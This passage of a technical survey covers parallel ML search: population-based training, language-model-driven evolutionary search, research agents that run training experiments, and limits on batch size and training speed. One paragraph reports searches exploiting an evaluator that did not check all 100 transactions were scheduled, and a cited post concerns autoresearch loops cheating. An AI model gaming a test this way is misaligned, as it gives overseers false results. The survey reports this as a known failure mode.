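Doulazmi and colleagues consider that assumption quite strong and prefer to observe long-term results directly. Their multiple-frequency version has four populations of eight, which make decisions every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. If a member of a slow population is better than one in a fast population, the fast one copies its weights and settings. If the fast one is better, the slow one copies only its weights, so that hasty choices of settings can't spread to the slow populations. This version had the best score on all five tasks, both after 50 million steps and after a billion.

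Both remedies use some of the parallel workers to judge candidates over a longer period, so they need enough workers to divide up. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five variants on eight tasks. With only eight workers in total, FIRE PBT did worst, and they suggest that its separate populations were too small.

Other researchers have tried to choose the new settings more cleverly. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random changes with a statistical model. Their method, PB2, records how much each setting improved the score over an interval, and at what stage of training. It then picks settings that are promising or that it knows little about, while avoiding those too similar to ones already under test.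 With just four workers, PB2 scored 276 on a walking task, compared with 223 for PBT, and 235 on a landing task, compared with 159. (Random search scored 234 and 161, so ordinary PBT gained nothing from such a small population.)

PB2's mathematical guarantee doesn't remove the short-horizon bias. A run's final score is its starting score plus the gains from each interval, so Parker-Holder and colleagues treat the best schedule as the one that maximises every gain. But each choice also changes the weights from which all later gains start. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, show that methods of this type approach the results of the greedy schedule, which takes the largest immediate gain every time, rather than those of the best schedule. In their experiments, these methods tended to be greedier than ordinary PBT. This helped when short-term gains led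 to good long-term results and hurt when they didn't, and none of the five variants was best in both cases.

### Restarts

A population that has settled on a poor solution can also start again without losing everything it has learned. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022), or BG-PBT, added restarts to statistically guided choices. When progress stalls, or once it has used a fixed share of its budget, the method creates a new generation of networks and trains them to imitate the best network from the previous generation.

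Chebykin and colleagues' iterated version also restarts when progress slows, but it doubles the interval each time. It begins with intervals of 1% of the run, which bring quick early gains. At each restart, half of the population gets a weakened copy of the old weights and the other half gets random weights.

The best fixed interval varied greatly between their tasks. The existing variants did best on Humanoid with intervals of 10% or 33% of the run, and on Hopper with 1% or 3.3%. A researcher who doesn't know the right interval has to try several, and doing those runs one after another loses much of PBT's advantage in elapsed time.

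With eight workers, the iterated version clearly beat the other variants when their intervals were untuned. When each of the other variants could use the best of four intervals, and so had four times the compute, it was still significantly better than all of them except BG-PBT, which scored slightly but not significantly higher. In a separate test, keeping the interval constant after each restart lowered performance substantially.

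### Language models

Researchers have rarely used PBT to train language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Eight copies of a four-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles, each on four GPUs for 66 hours. The search could change the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and even the loss function.

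They adapted PBT in two ways. First, they compared members' scores after equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps, because some settings make training steps much slower. Second, a member had to be well behind the leader before it copied anything, because the scores were noisy. With 229 validation puzzles and one answer to each, chance alone would typically shift a score of 75% by about three points. A member in the bottom quarter that was only moderately behind kept its weights and got new settings.

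The researchers started the experiment once from settings they had tuned by hand and once from plausible but poor ones. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved near the end of training by the average member and by the member with the best validation score.

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best | Poor start, average | Poor start, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
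| PBT, copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Full PBT | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

When PBT started from good settings, it raised the average on these puzzles by about two points but barely improved the best model, so someone who needs only one model would have gained almost nothing. Xu and colleagues report larger differences on their other three benchmarks.

Independent training from the poor start improved at first and then collapsed, while PBT ended within 1.3 points of the best model from the tuned runs. Xu and colleagues had found the tuned settings over successive trial runs, so PBT recovered most of the benefit of that serial work in the time of one run. People still had to choose sensible ranges for the settings, and the poor start lay inside those ranges.

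### What a new candidate can inherit

A network can keep its weights when the learning rate or loss function changes, because its architecture stays the same. In Xu and colleagues' main run on the puzzles, the population kept switching between two reinforcement learning losses throughout training.

Optimizers are a little harder to switch during a run. *Simultaneous Training of First- and Second-Order Optimizers in Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pfeiffer and Eivazi, 2024) combines optimizers that use only gradients with others that also use curvature in one population. The network's weights work with either kind, but optimizers often store information from earlier steps. AdamW, for example, keeps a running average of squared gradients, and Lion doesn't. A member that switched from AdamW to Lion could drop this average, but one that switched back would have to rebuild it. With common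 settings, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps, half of a 2,000-step trial, so the short test could put the new optimizer at a disadvantage.

A change of architecture can make the old weights unusable. If a new layer has a different shape, the old layer's weights don't fit it. Dalibard and Jaderberg described including such changes in PBT as an open question.

Chebykin, Dushatskiy and colleagues, in *Shrink-Perturb Improves Architecture Mixing during Population Based Training for Neural Architecture Search*, found a partial answer. They replace each weak network with a mixture of two good ones. The new network starts as a copy of the better parent and takes about a quarter of its layers, with their weights, from the other. Since those layers learned to work with different neighbours, the method shrinks their weights and adds noise:

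new weights = 0.4 × inherited weights + 0.1 × random weights

They tested this on image generation, where a lower error score (FID) is better, and on teaching a simulated four-legged robot to run, where a higher score is better.

| Method | Image error | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 16.79 | 616 |
| Copying good networks, no mixing | 14.90 | 672 |
| Mixing, random weights in new layers | 15.06 | 532 |
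| Mixing, exact copies of weights | 14.94 | 699 |
| Mixing, shrunken weights plus noise | 13.25 | 801 |

Each result is the average of three runs, and the image errors varied enough between runs that small differences mean little. On the robot task, the search did worse than random search when new layers started with random weights. On the image task, copying good networks without changing any architecture gave about half of the improvement, so part of the benefit came from spreading well-trained weights, as in ordinary PBT.

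The method works only if the layers are interchangeable, meaning that each can take the previous layer's output and produce output the next layer can use. It also has to wait for the slowest network in every round to avoid evaluation-time bias.

BG-PBT trains a new network to imitate an old one, which works even when none of the old network's weights fit the new one. But the imitation takes training time, and its design depends on the task. When Chebykin and colleagues used imitation instead of weakened weights in their iterated version, performance on two robot tasks was about the same.

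### Using a schedule again

PBT directly produces a trained model, but someone searching for a learning algorithm wants a procedure that works again from new random weights. The hyperparameter schedule PBT finds therefore has to be useful without the population that produced it.

For image classification, reusing a schedule to train new networks often works. Chebykin and colleagues did this with the best schedules from their iterated version of population-based training. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was 73.4%, compared with 73.0% in the original runs. Accuracy on two other image sets was also as good as in the original runs.

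On the Humanoid task, the typical score fell by about 25%, from 9,272 to 6,939, and results varied much more. The original figures come from the best member of a population, while a new run is a single attempt. This difference is a more likely explanation for the drop than the loss of inherited weights, because schedules from asynchronous successive halving, which never copies weights between members, also lost about 25%, falling from 8,241 to 6,197.

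Xu and colleagues tried a simpler form of reuse on a mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks. They combined the population's final settings into one fixed set and used it to train eight new models. These models did better than the original independent runs but not as well as PBT. The population had found better settings, but keeping them fixed lost the benefit of changing settings during the run and passing on good weights.

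### From settings to learning algorithms

The three parts of an *AutoML-Zero* program give a rough idea of which changes to a learning algorithm PBT could test. A change to Learn, which adjusts the memory during training, could often continue from a half-trained state if it used the same memory in much the same way. A change to Predict might make the trained numbers meaningless, as a new architecture would. A change to Setup would have no effect mid-run, because Setup has already finished.

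Even a change to Learn gets only a limited test. A rule that works well late in training may fail on random weights, and the search may discard a slow-acting rule before its benefit shows. Confirming that a new rule works from the beginning of training takes at least one more full run. If the rule passes, the search and confirmation together last about two runs, far fewer than the 200 that sequential tuning would need in the translation example. If it fails, the search has to go back and use another run.

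PBT is also useful inside a search that still trains every new algorithm from scratch. An algorithm can perform poorly just because its learning rate is wrong. With a small population for each algorithm, the search could tune the settings during the evaluation instead of in a series of extra runs. It would then test fewer algorithms at a time. With 1,000 workers, it could test 125 algorithms with eight members each, or 31 with 32 members each. Each generation would still last as long as a full training run.

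## Depth against breadth when a language model writes the candidates

Population-based training tunes an algorithm's settings during a run but does not write the algorithm. Many searches now use a language model for that, and the model proposes changes based on earlier programs and their scores. Good proposals could reduce the number of generations a search needs and change how much it gains from testing many candidates at once.

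### Edits from a model that reads the scores

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, used a language model in place of random mutation and found new constructions in mathematics. AlphaEvolve extended the method in May 2025 to algorithms and low-level hardware code, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describe roughly the same cycle:

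1. The system draws a parent program from a database of programs and their scores.
2. It writes a prompt containing the task, the parent, some other earlier programs and their scores.
3. The language model replies with its reasoning and a set of edits to the parent.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into the database.

A search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, often on several islands with migration. AlphaEvolve evaluates candidates asynchronously, because the evaluator is often the bottleneck. One version allowed each program up to 1,000 seconds.

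Later systems also adapt the search itself. *EvoX* (2026) has the language model write a new search strategy when progress stalls, and *AdaEvolve* (2026) has it suggest new high-level tactics.

### What better proposals do to the exchange rate

A random mutation usually changes one detail, but a language model can replace a program's whole method in one edit. Better proposals can therefore reduce the number of generations a search needs. Fahradyan, Geikyan and colleagues (2025) measured this in molecular design in *Towards Scaling Laws for Language Model Powered Evolutionary Algorithms*. A model with 380 million parameters needed 2.3 times as many evolutionary steps to match one with 3.2 billion.

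Better proposals can also make parallel width less useful. Suppose a search keeps at most one improvement per generation, and each proposal is an improvement with probability p. Finding an improvement takes 1/p generations on average with one proposal per generation, and one generation with unlimited proposals. Unless the best of many improvements is much bigger than a typical one, extra width can therefore speed up the search by a factor of at most 1/p, which shrinks as proposals get better.

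Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an experiment on improving training code in which the search accepted 67% of the proposals from GPT-5.4 and 17% of those from Spark, a faster model. The limit on the speedup is about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 and about six for Spark. It is 35 for Karpathy's agent, which kept one change in 35.

Breadth also helps less when the candidates are similar. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models generally gain less from parallel attempts at the same question, although this varied between benchmarks.

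On the other hand, a prompt that includes several programs lets the model combine their improvements, which can make width more useful.

### Splitting a budget of 512 calls

The most direct experiment on depth and width is by Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*. They fixed the number of calls to the language model, C, and varied how they divided it:

C = T × N

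T is the number of generations and N is the number of candidates in each, so the search produces C = N × T candidates in total. All N candidates in a generation are edits of the best program so far. When T = 1, the model writes C independent edits of the starting program and the search keeps the best, which is called best-of-N. When N = 1, the search is a single chain of C edits.

They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The three tasks came from geometry:

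- Circle packing: fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.
- Min-max distance: place 16 points in a plane so that the smallest distance between two points is as large as possible relative to the largest.
- Heilbronn triangle: place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

A score of 1 matches the best published result. The larger models had budgets of 8 to 512 calls and the two smallest had at most 128. Xing and colleagues ran every combination with ten random seeds.

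Using more than one generation usually helped. With 128 calls, the best split beat best-of-N by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on min-max distance for the 8B model. The largest gain at that budget was 0.213, for the 4B model on min-max distance. With 512 calls, the 8B model's score on the Heilbronn task rose from 0.339 to 0.672. But Llama gained nothing on circle packing, and the 8B model gained only 0.016 on min-max distance, which could easily be chance.

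### The fitted formula

Let V be the average score, so that 1 − V is the gap to the best published result. Xing and colleagues fitted this formula to the gaps:

ln(1 − V) = β₀ + a ln T + b ln N + c ln T ln N

The coefficients a and b describe how quickly the gap shrinks with more generations and more candidates. If c is negative, each makes the other more effective, which favours a balanced split. For the 8B model, the coefficients were:

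| Task | β₀ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | −0.020 | −0.602 | −0.496 | −0.027 |
| Min-max distance | −0.590 | −0.208 | −0.290 | −0.106 |

With 512 calls, ln 512 is 6.24. At either extreme, T or N is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the last term disappears. For circle packing this gives

one chain of 512: e^(−0.020 − 0.602 × 6.24) ≈ 0.023

one generation of 512: e^(−0.020 − 0.496 × 6.24) ≈ 0.044

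The table compares the fitted gaps with measured ones. The last row gives the formula's value for 16 generations of 32 and the smallest gap measured at any split.

| Split | Circle packing, fitted | Circle packing, measured | Min-max distance, fitted | Min-max distance, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 generations of 1 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1 generation of 512 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
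| Balanced | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The fit is poor for circle packing at this budget because Xing and colleagues excluded all results with a score above 0.97, the range the 8B model ended up in. The fit is better for min-max distance, where the single chain also did worst in practice and one generation of 512 came close to the best split.

### Why a single chain gets stuck

Xing and colleagues read the programs from ten single-chain runs on each task and found that a run's outcome depended mainly on the kind of program it settled on early.

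In circle packing, the good programs call a numerical optimizer from SciPy, a standard scientific library, to adjust the circles. Programs that place the circles in fixed rows can't score much above 0.89. In one run, the model first used the optimizer in generation 13, which raised the score from 0.56 to 0.84, and the score reached 0.998 by generation 24. In another run, the model rearranged rows for 437 generations and reached 0.82, then jumped to 0.98 when it tried the optimizer. Depth works well on this task because the model usually tries the optimizer eventually in a long chain.

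In the min-max distance problem, the search can get stuck on programs that use a numerical optimizer. The best simple solution puts five points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which takes about 15 lines of code and scores 0.960. Optimizers tend to stop at worse arrangements, and small edits to the programs that use them rarely help. One run settled on such a program in generation 8 with a score of 0.67 and did not improve in the remaining 504 generations. Only three of the ten chains found the two-circle solution.

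With 32 proposals in the first generation instead of one, the search is more likely to find the two-circle solution before it settles on another approach. The smallest average gap measured, 0.04, is almost exactly the gap this solution leaves, so most runs at the best split probably found it.

Extra candidates here protect against a bad start, whereas in the random searches on OneMax they mainly allowed a larger step in each generation. Separate chains would provide similar protection, and they can all run at once. If three chains in ten succeed, at least one of ten chains will succeed 97% of the time.

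### When time is short and calls are free

A fixed number of calls is the right constraint for somebody paying by the call. A laboratory with plenty of processors and a deadline has a fixed number of generations instead, and can make each as wide as it likes. For that case, the formula can be rewritten as

1 − V = e^β₀ × T^a × N^(b + c ln T)

With 30 generations, the exponent of N is −0.59 for circle packing and −0.65 for min-max distance, so each doubling of the number of candidates cuts the gap by about a third. The laboratory would run every generation it had time for and add as many candidates as it could, so the best way to split a budget no longer matters.

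According to the fit, a wider search needs far fewer generations. On circle packing, 16 generations of 32 candidates leave the same gap as a single chain of about 430 generations, so 32 times the width cuts the number of generations by a factor of 27. On min-max distance, the formula gives an equivalent chain of more than 250,000 generations. That figure is meaningless as a forecast, but it reflects how often single chains got stuck.

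Extending this to much larger searches would be a mistake. For the laboratory with 30 days and one-day evaluations, going from 1,000 candidates per generation to a million would shrink the min-max gap 89-fold, while keeping 1,000 candidates but running 2,880 generations would shrink it 73-fold. By this reckoning, a thousand times as many workers would help slightly more than evaluations 96 times as short. Under the logarithmic bounds, the extra workers would help only about as much as 30 more generations.

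Nothing in the data supports the more optimistic answer. The largest searches used 512 calls, while the optimistic case needs 30 million. Theory also allows nearly linear speedups for blind mutation at widths of ten or more, so a good exchange rate at a width of 32 doesn't show that informed proposals avoid the logarithmic limit.

The formula also doesn't account for barriers. It predicts a min-max gap of 0.003 with 30 generations of 1,000 candidates, but a search can't get below 0.04 without replacing the two-circle solution with a different one. If the model never proposes one, running more copies of the same prompt won't help.

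The formula isn't stable across models either. For Llama on circle packing it explains only a third of the variation, and the interaction term for the Qwen models on that task could be zero. Xing and colleagues call the fit a descriptive summary rather than a predictive law.

### Moving calls between runs

Since identical runs end so differently, Xing and colleagues also tried moving calls from bad runs to good ones. Their method, BaSE, starts ten runs and treats them as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. After each score, it allocates the next call, balancing runs that look good against runs it has barely tried.

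With 512 calls, this raised the average score across eight combinations of model and task by 12.3% over the best island-based system. That figure uses the best of three bandit rules for each combination. About four fifths of the gain came from Llama, which did badly with the other systems. Giving each call to one of the ten runs at random gave a gain of about 4.5%, so a good part of the benefit comes just from having several runs.

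BaSE saves calls but not necessarily time, because each decision uses the latest score and the basic version therefore makes its choices one after another. A laboratory with enough workers could continue all ten runs at full speed instead of choosing between them.

### The best split keeps moving

Other experiments also found no split between depth and breadth that works everywhere. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search systems on five tasks with GPT-5-mini, using 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of runs and steps.

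With about 800 proposals for a program that schedules work on language-model servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. With the full 8,000 proposals, EvoX reached its best score on that task after 60 steps, and longer runs did not improve it. But the differences between splits could be very small. At full depth, EvoX scored 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with 40.

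More runs also give a search more chances to find a fault in the test. In one task, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions quickly, but the evaluator didn't check that they had scheduled all of them. Two of 40 AdaEvolve runs produced programs that scheduled only one transaction, which scored over four times as high as any earlier result. A wide search keeps only its top scorer, so one such program is enough to spoil the result.

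Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, tested coding agents that work on long programming tasks, using GPT-5.5. They kept the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) fixed and varied the number of agents. On a task that involved speeding up a small program, where fewer processor cycles are better, they measured:

| Agents | Cycles at 25% of budget | Hours | Cycles at full budget | Hours |
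|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,151 | 27.5 | 1,109 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 1,149 | 11.8 | 1,112 | 39.0 |
| 7 | 1,488 | 5.1 | 1,113 | 18.3 |
| 15 | 1,325 | 4.3 | 1,107 | 14.8 |

Seven or 15 agents did worse on a small budget but caught up by the end. They were much faster in elapsed time, with 15 agents getting further in 15 hours than one agent did in 27. On four larger software tasks, the best number of agents was one, three or seven, depending on the task. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

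Zhang and colleagues used a coordinating agent to give the other agents separate jobs. Without those assignments, agents repeatedly built the same feature, and average progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%. Breadth is evidently useful partly because the proposals differ from one another.

### How many candidates to run at once

Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. In the documentation, Google says the setting with the greatest effect on a run is concurrency, the number of programs the system generates and evaluates at the same time.

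| Concurrency | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | A sequential chain that closes in on one local optimum, with the lowest throughput |
| 3–12 | The usual range, balancing new ideas against refinement |
| 13–30 | Broad exploration, for problems with many local optima |

It suggests starting with ten, then increasing the number if scores level off and reducing it if many programs fail. It advises against going above 30 because of the language-model service's capacity, so this advice isn't evidence that wider searches stop improving.

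Google also recommends higher concurrency when evaluations take more than five minutes, to keep the system busy, and lower concurrency when they take under ten seconds, so that each program can build on the one before. This makes good use of the machines, but searches with slow tests get the least depth, because each step takes longer and more candidates start without the latest results.

A student project, *Accelerating LLM Guided Search with Parallel Exploration*, measured the trade-off on a small scale. The students asked a 27-billion-parameter model for eight edits of the same parent at once, which let the graphics processor run the shared prompt once and reuse the work. This cut the time per candidate on circle packing from 65.7 to 14.0 seconds.

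The share of candidates that improved on earlier results fell from 9.8% to 4.3%, because the siblings resembled each other. Improvements per hour still rose. Counting only the language model's time,

one at a time: 3,600 / 65.7 × 9.8% ≈ 5.4 per hour

eight at a time: 3,600 / 14.0 × 4.3% ≈ 11 per hour

So eight siblings roughly doubled the rate of improvement. Part of this came from the cheaper prompts and not from parallel search as such.

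The students then tried to save more time by starting the next batch before the current one had finished. The new prompts lacked the last eight programs, and the search stalled near 0.975 instead of reaching 0.999. Asynchronous evolution has the same problem with out-of-date results. Adding the missing programs to the prompts, even before their evaluations had finished, let the search reach 0.999 again. The project used only three random seeds and two tasks, so it is only a useful illustration.

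### Agents that run training experiments

Most of the tasks so far have tests that take seconds or minutes and don't train anything, but some searches with language models do evolve learning algorithms. Sygkounas and colleagues evolved reinforcement learning rules, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the algorithms by which several agents learn to play against one another, and scored the rewritten algorithms on small proxy games.

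The best-known experiments on training code use autoresearch, the program Karpathy used for his 700 experiments. In each experiment, an agent changes the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the error on validation data falls. Red Hat (2026) ran 198 experiments without human help. The agent kept 29 changes, about one in seven, and reduced the error by 2.3%.

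SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on clusters, gave the same task to Claude Code with 16 GPUs. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. It reduced the error by 2.9%, from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte.

With 16 GPUs, the agent switched from trying one change at a time to testing grids of 10 to 13 settings together. It tried six model widths in one five-minute round and used the trend to choose a model twice as wide as the original. It could also test combinations of settings directly, which a search that changes one setting at a time may miss.

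SkyPilot reports that this was nine times as fast as a simulated sequential agent, which would have taken about 72 hours. The factor of nine is the ratio of experiments per hour (90 to 10), so SkyPilot seems to assume that both agents would need the same experiments. A sequential agent that used each result to choose the next experiment might have needed fewer, or it might have missed the wider network.

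Each round took about six minutes including the agent's own work, so eight hours allowed a chain of only about 80 experiments, however many GPUs there were. The first 200 experiments provided 0.022 of the total gain of 0.029, and the last 200 added almost nothing. SkyPilot's explanation is that further gains would need new architectural ideas or longer training runs, not more five-minute tests of the same settings.

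### Eight GPUs with and without inheritance

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. It tested agents from Meta on 30 past machine learning competitions, in which they had to write and train predictive models. A single training run could last up to nine hours. An asynchronous evolutionary search chose which earlier solutions to improve or combine, and each worker had its own GPU.

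The scores are average positions on the competitions' leaderboards, where 100 means first place. The standard errors are about three to four points.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, every attempt from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, newer language model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

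Eight GPUs did at least as well in three hours as one GPU did in 24, so at first the speedup was about linear. But after 24 and 72 hours, eight GPUs did no better than four, within the margin of error.

The agents in the fourth row worked without serial depth. They wrote every solution from scratch, and the search kept the best. On eight GPUs, their best score rose quickly at first but levelled off at about the score that one GPU eventually reached when agents built on earlier results. After 72 hours, it was 11 points below that of the agents on eight GPUs that shared and improved earlier solutions.

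The last row shows how much the search depends on the quality of proposals. With Gemini 3.1, it took three hours to reach the score that took 24 hours with Gemini 3.0. Some of this may come from memory, since many winning solutions to these competitions are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search could simply give a model more chances to recall one.

They also fitted a formula for the score P after t hours with N workers, using the results for the older model:

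g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

In this formula, the score depends on workers and hours only through their logarithms. Eight workers after three hours get the same score as one worker after about 36 hours. The formula also implies that the best number of workers grows with the square root of the total GPU-hours, so with four times the compute, it is best to run twice as many workers for twice as long.

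The formula covers only one to eight workers. It predicts a gain of almost four points from the last doubling at 72 hours, whereas the experiment found none. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is another reason not to apply the formula to thousands of workers.

More hardware doesn't always help a research agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents carried out whole research projects and wrote papers about them. Experiments took 67% to 83% of the elapsed time. Yet one agent's papers scored slightly lower on average when it had eight H100 GPUs instead of a single older GPU. The agent's ideas or its execution of them evidently limited the scores more than the hardware did.

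Each step of the search takes longer when the model being trained is larger. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an agent that revises the data and code for post-training a 30-billion-parameter model. Every trial is a complete post-training run, so, according to the paper, such a search can no longer rely on retries that take little compute.

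## How short a training run can be made

When every trial is a complete training run, the length of that run sets the pace of the search. It follows from two numbers:

training time = number of steps × time per step

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model for 254,313 steps of about 0.56 seconds each on 160 GPUs, which took 40 hours. The steps have to run in order because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. Extra hardware can shorten the run by making each step faster, or by getting more out of each step so that fewer are needed.

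### What a larger batch buys

Each training step estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and different GPUs can process different parts of the batch at the same time. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and averaging ten times as many examples in one step makes nearly as much progress as ten small-batch steps in a row. Once the estimate is close to the true gradient, more examples hardly change it.

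McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this. With a batch of B examples, a step reduces the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

Here ΔL_max is the reduction in loss from an exact gradient, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale, which measures how much gradients differ between examples relative to their average. A batch as large as the noise scale achieves half of this maximum reduction, and a batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%.

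For a whole run that has to reach a given performance, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

The number of steps S and the number of examples E that a run needs to reach a target are related by (S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1, where S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach the target with any batch size, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. If a run takes twice the minimum number of steps, both brackets equal 1, and the run needs twice the minimum data. At 1.1 times the minimum steps, the first bracket is 0.1, so the second must be 10, and the run needs 11 times the minimum data.

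| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical batch size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and less than doubles the compute. Beyond that, more hardware can at most halve the steps again. This limit is stricter than the one on search width, where gains grow logarithmically and extra candidates always add a little.

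Across eight tasks, McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of time steps for agents playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rose as the loss fell, so a run can use larger batches later in training.

### Measurements on language models

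The 2018 theory assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They continued training saved versions of two OLMo language models, with one and seven billion parameters, for two billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, which accepts a doubling of the data.

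In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during training. This model reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps.

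Runs on more data can use larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a formula fitted to earlier measurements, where D is the number of training tokens:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

Dividing D by this batch size gives the number of steps:

| Training tokens | Critical batch size | Steps at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3.4 million tokens | 30,000 |
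| 1 trillion | 10 million tokens | 100,000 |
| 10 trillion | 30 million tokens | 340,000 |

So training on a hundred times as much data takes only about 11 times as many steps. The paper used the formula for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and the two lower rows assume it still holds beyond that.

The 40-hour run trained on 500 billion tokens in batches of about two million. According to the formula, it could have used batches of 7.2 million. With about 590 GPUs instead of 160 and the same time per step, it would have finished in 11 hours.

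A newer experiment suggests that the formula may underestimate the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens. Raising the batch size from 256,000 to two million tokens cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000, and the lowest achievable loss changed by no more than 0.004. The learning rate had to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

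The batch size that trains a model fastest doesn't always produce the best model. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final performance, and notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the optimal size.

### The time each step takes

Each step contains a second serial chain, because the data must pass through the model's layers in order and the gradient calculation must then pass through them in reverse. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analysed how much adding GPUs can speed this up.

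GPUs can split a batch between them, split the large matrices within a layer, or each handle different layers, working on different parts of the batch at once. In models with many specialised sub-networks, called experts, they can also split up the experts. Each of these splits leaves a GPU with less arithmetic but makes it exchange more data per operation. The layers must still be computed in order.

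Bandwidth, the amount of data the hardware can move per second, is usually the first limit on speed. Adding GPUs also adds bandwidth, so the run still gets faster, but not in proportion to the number of GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization, the share of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity in use, is typically inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. At those rates, making a run ten times as fast takes 22 to 32 times as many GPUs.

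Latency, the delay before even the smallest operation finishes, is a harder limit. On an A100 GPU, a matrix multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds to include communication between GPUs. In their simplified model, each of 100 blocks needs two multiplications in a row on the way forward and two on the way back:

100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step

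More GPUs can't make a step shorter than this minimum. Current training is far from it, since a single matrix multiplication in a large language model typically took between one and ten milliseconds when the paper was written.

"Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training" calculates that, for a three-month run, data movement starts to reduce hardware utilization seriously above about 10^28 floating-point operations (FLOP), and latency makes runs above about 10^31 FLOP impossible. If batch size and depth stay the same, both limits shrink with the square of the time available, so a nine-day run, a tenth as long, would face limits of about 10^26 and 10^29 FLOP.

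These limits are uncertain by an order of magnitude or two, largely because they depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of four million tokens. If a frontier run could use 17 million, the level Merrill and colleagues measured, the minimum time for a given run would fall to about a quarter. A wider model with fewer layers would also help, although it might not learn as well for the same compute. Better connections between GPUs might reduce latency tenfold at most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also leave out some of a real model's operations and assume that experts share the work evenly, so actual runs will probably reach their limits sooner.

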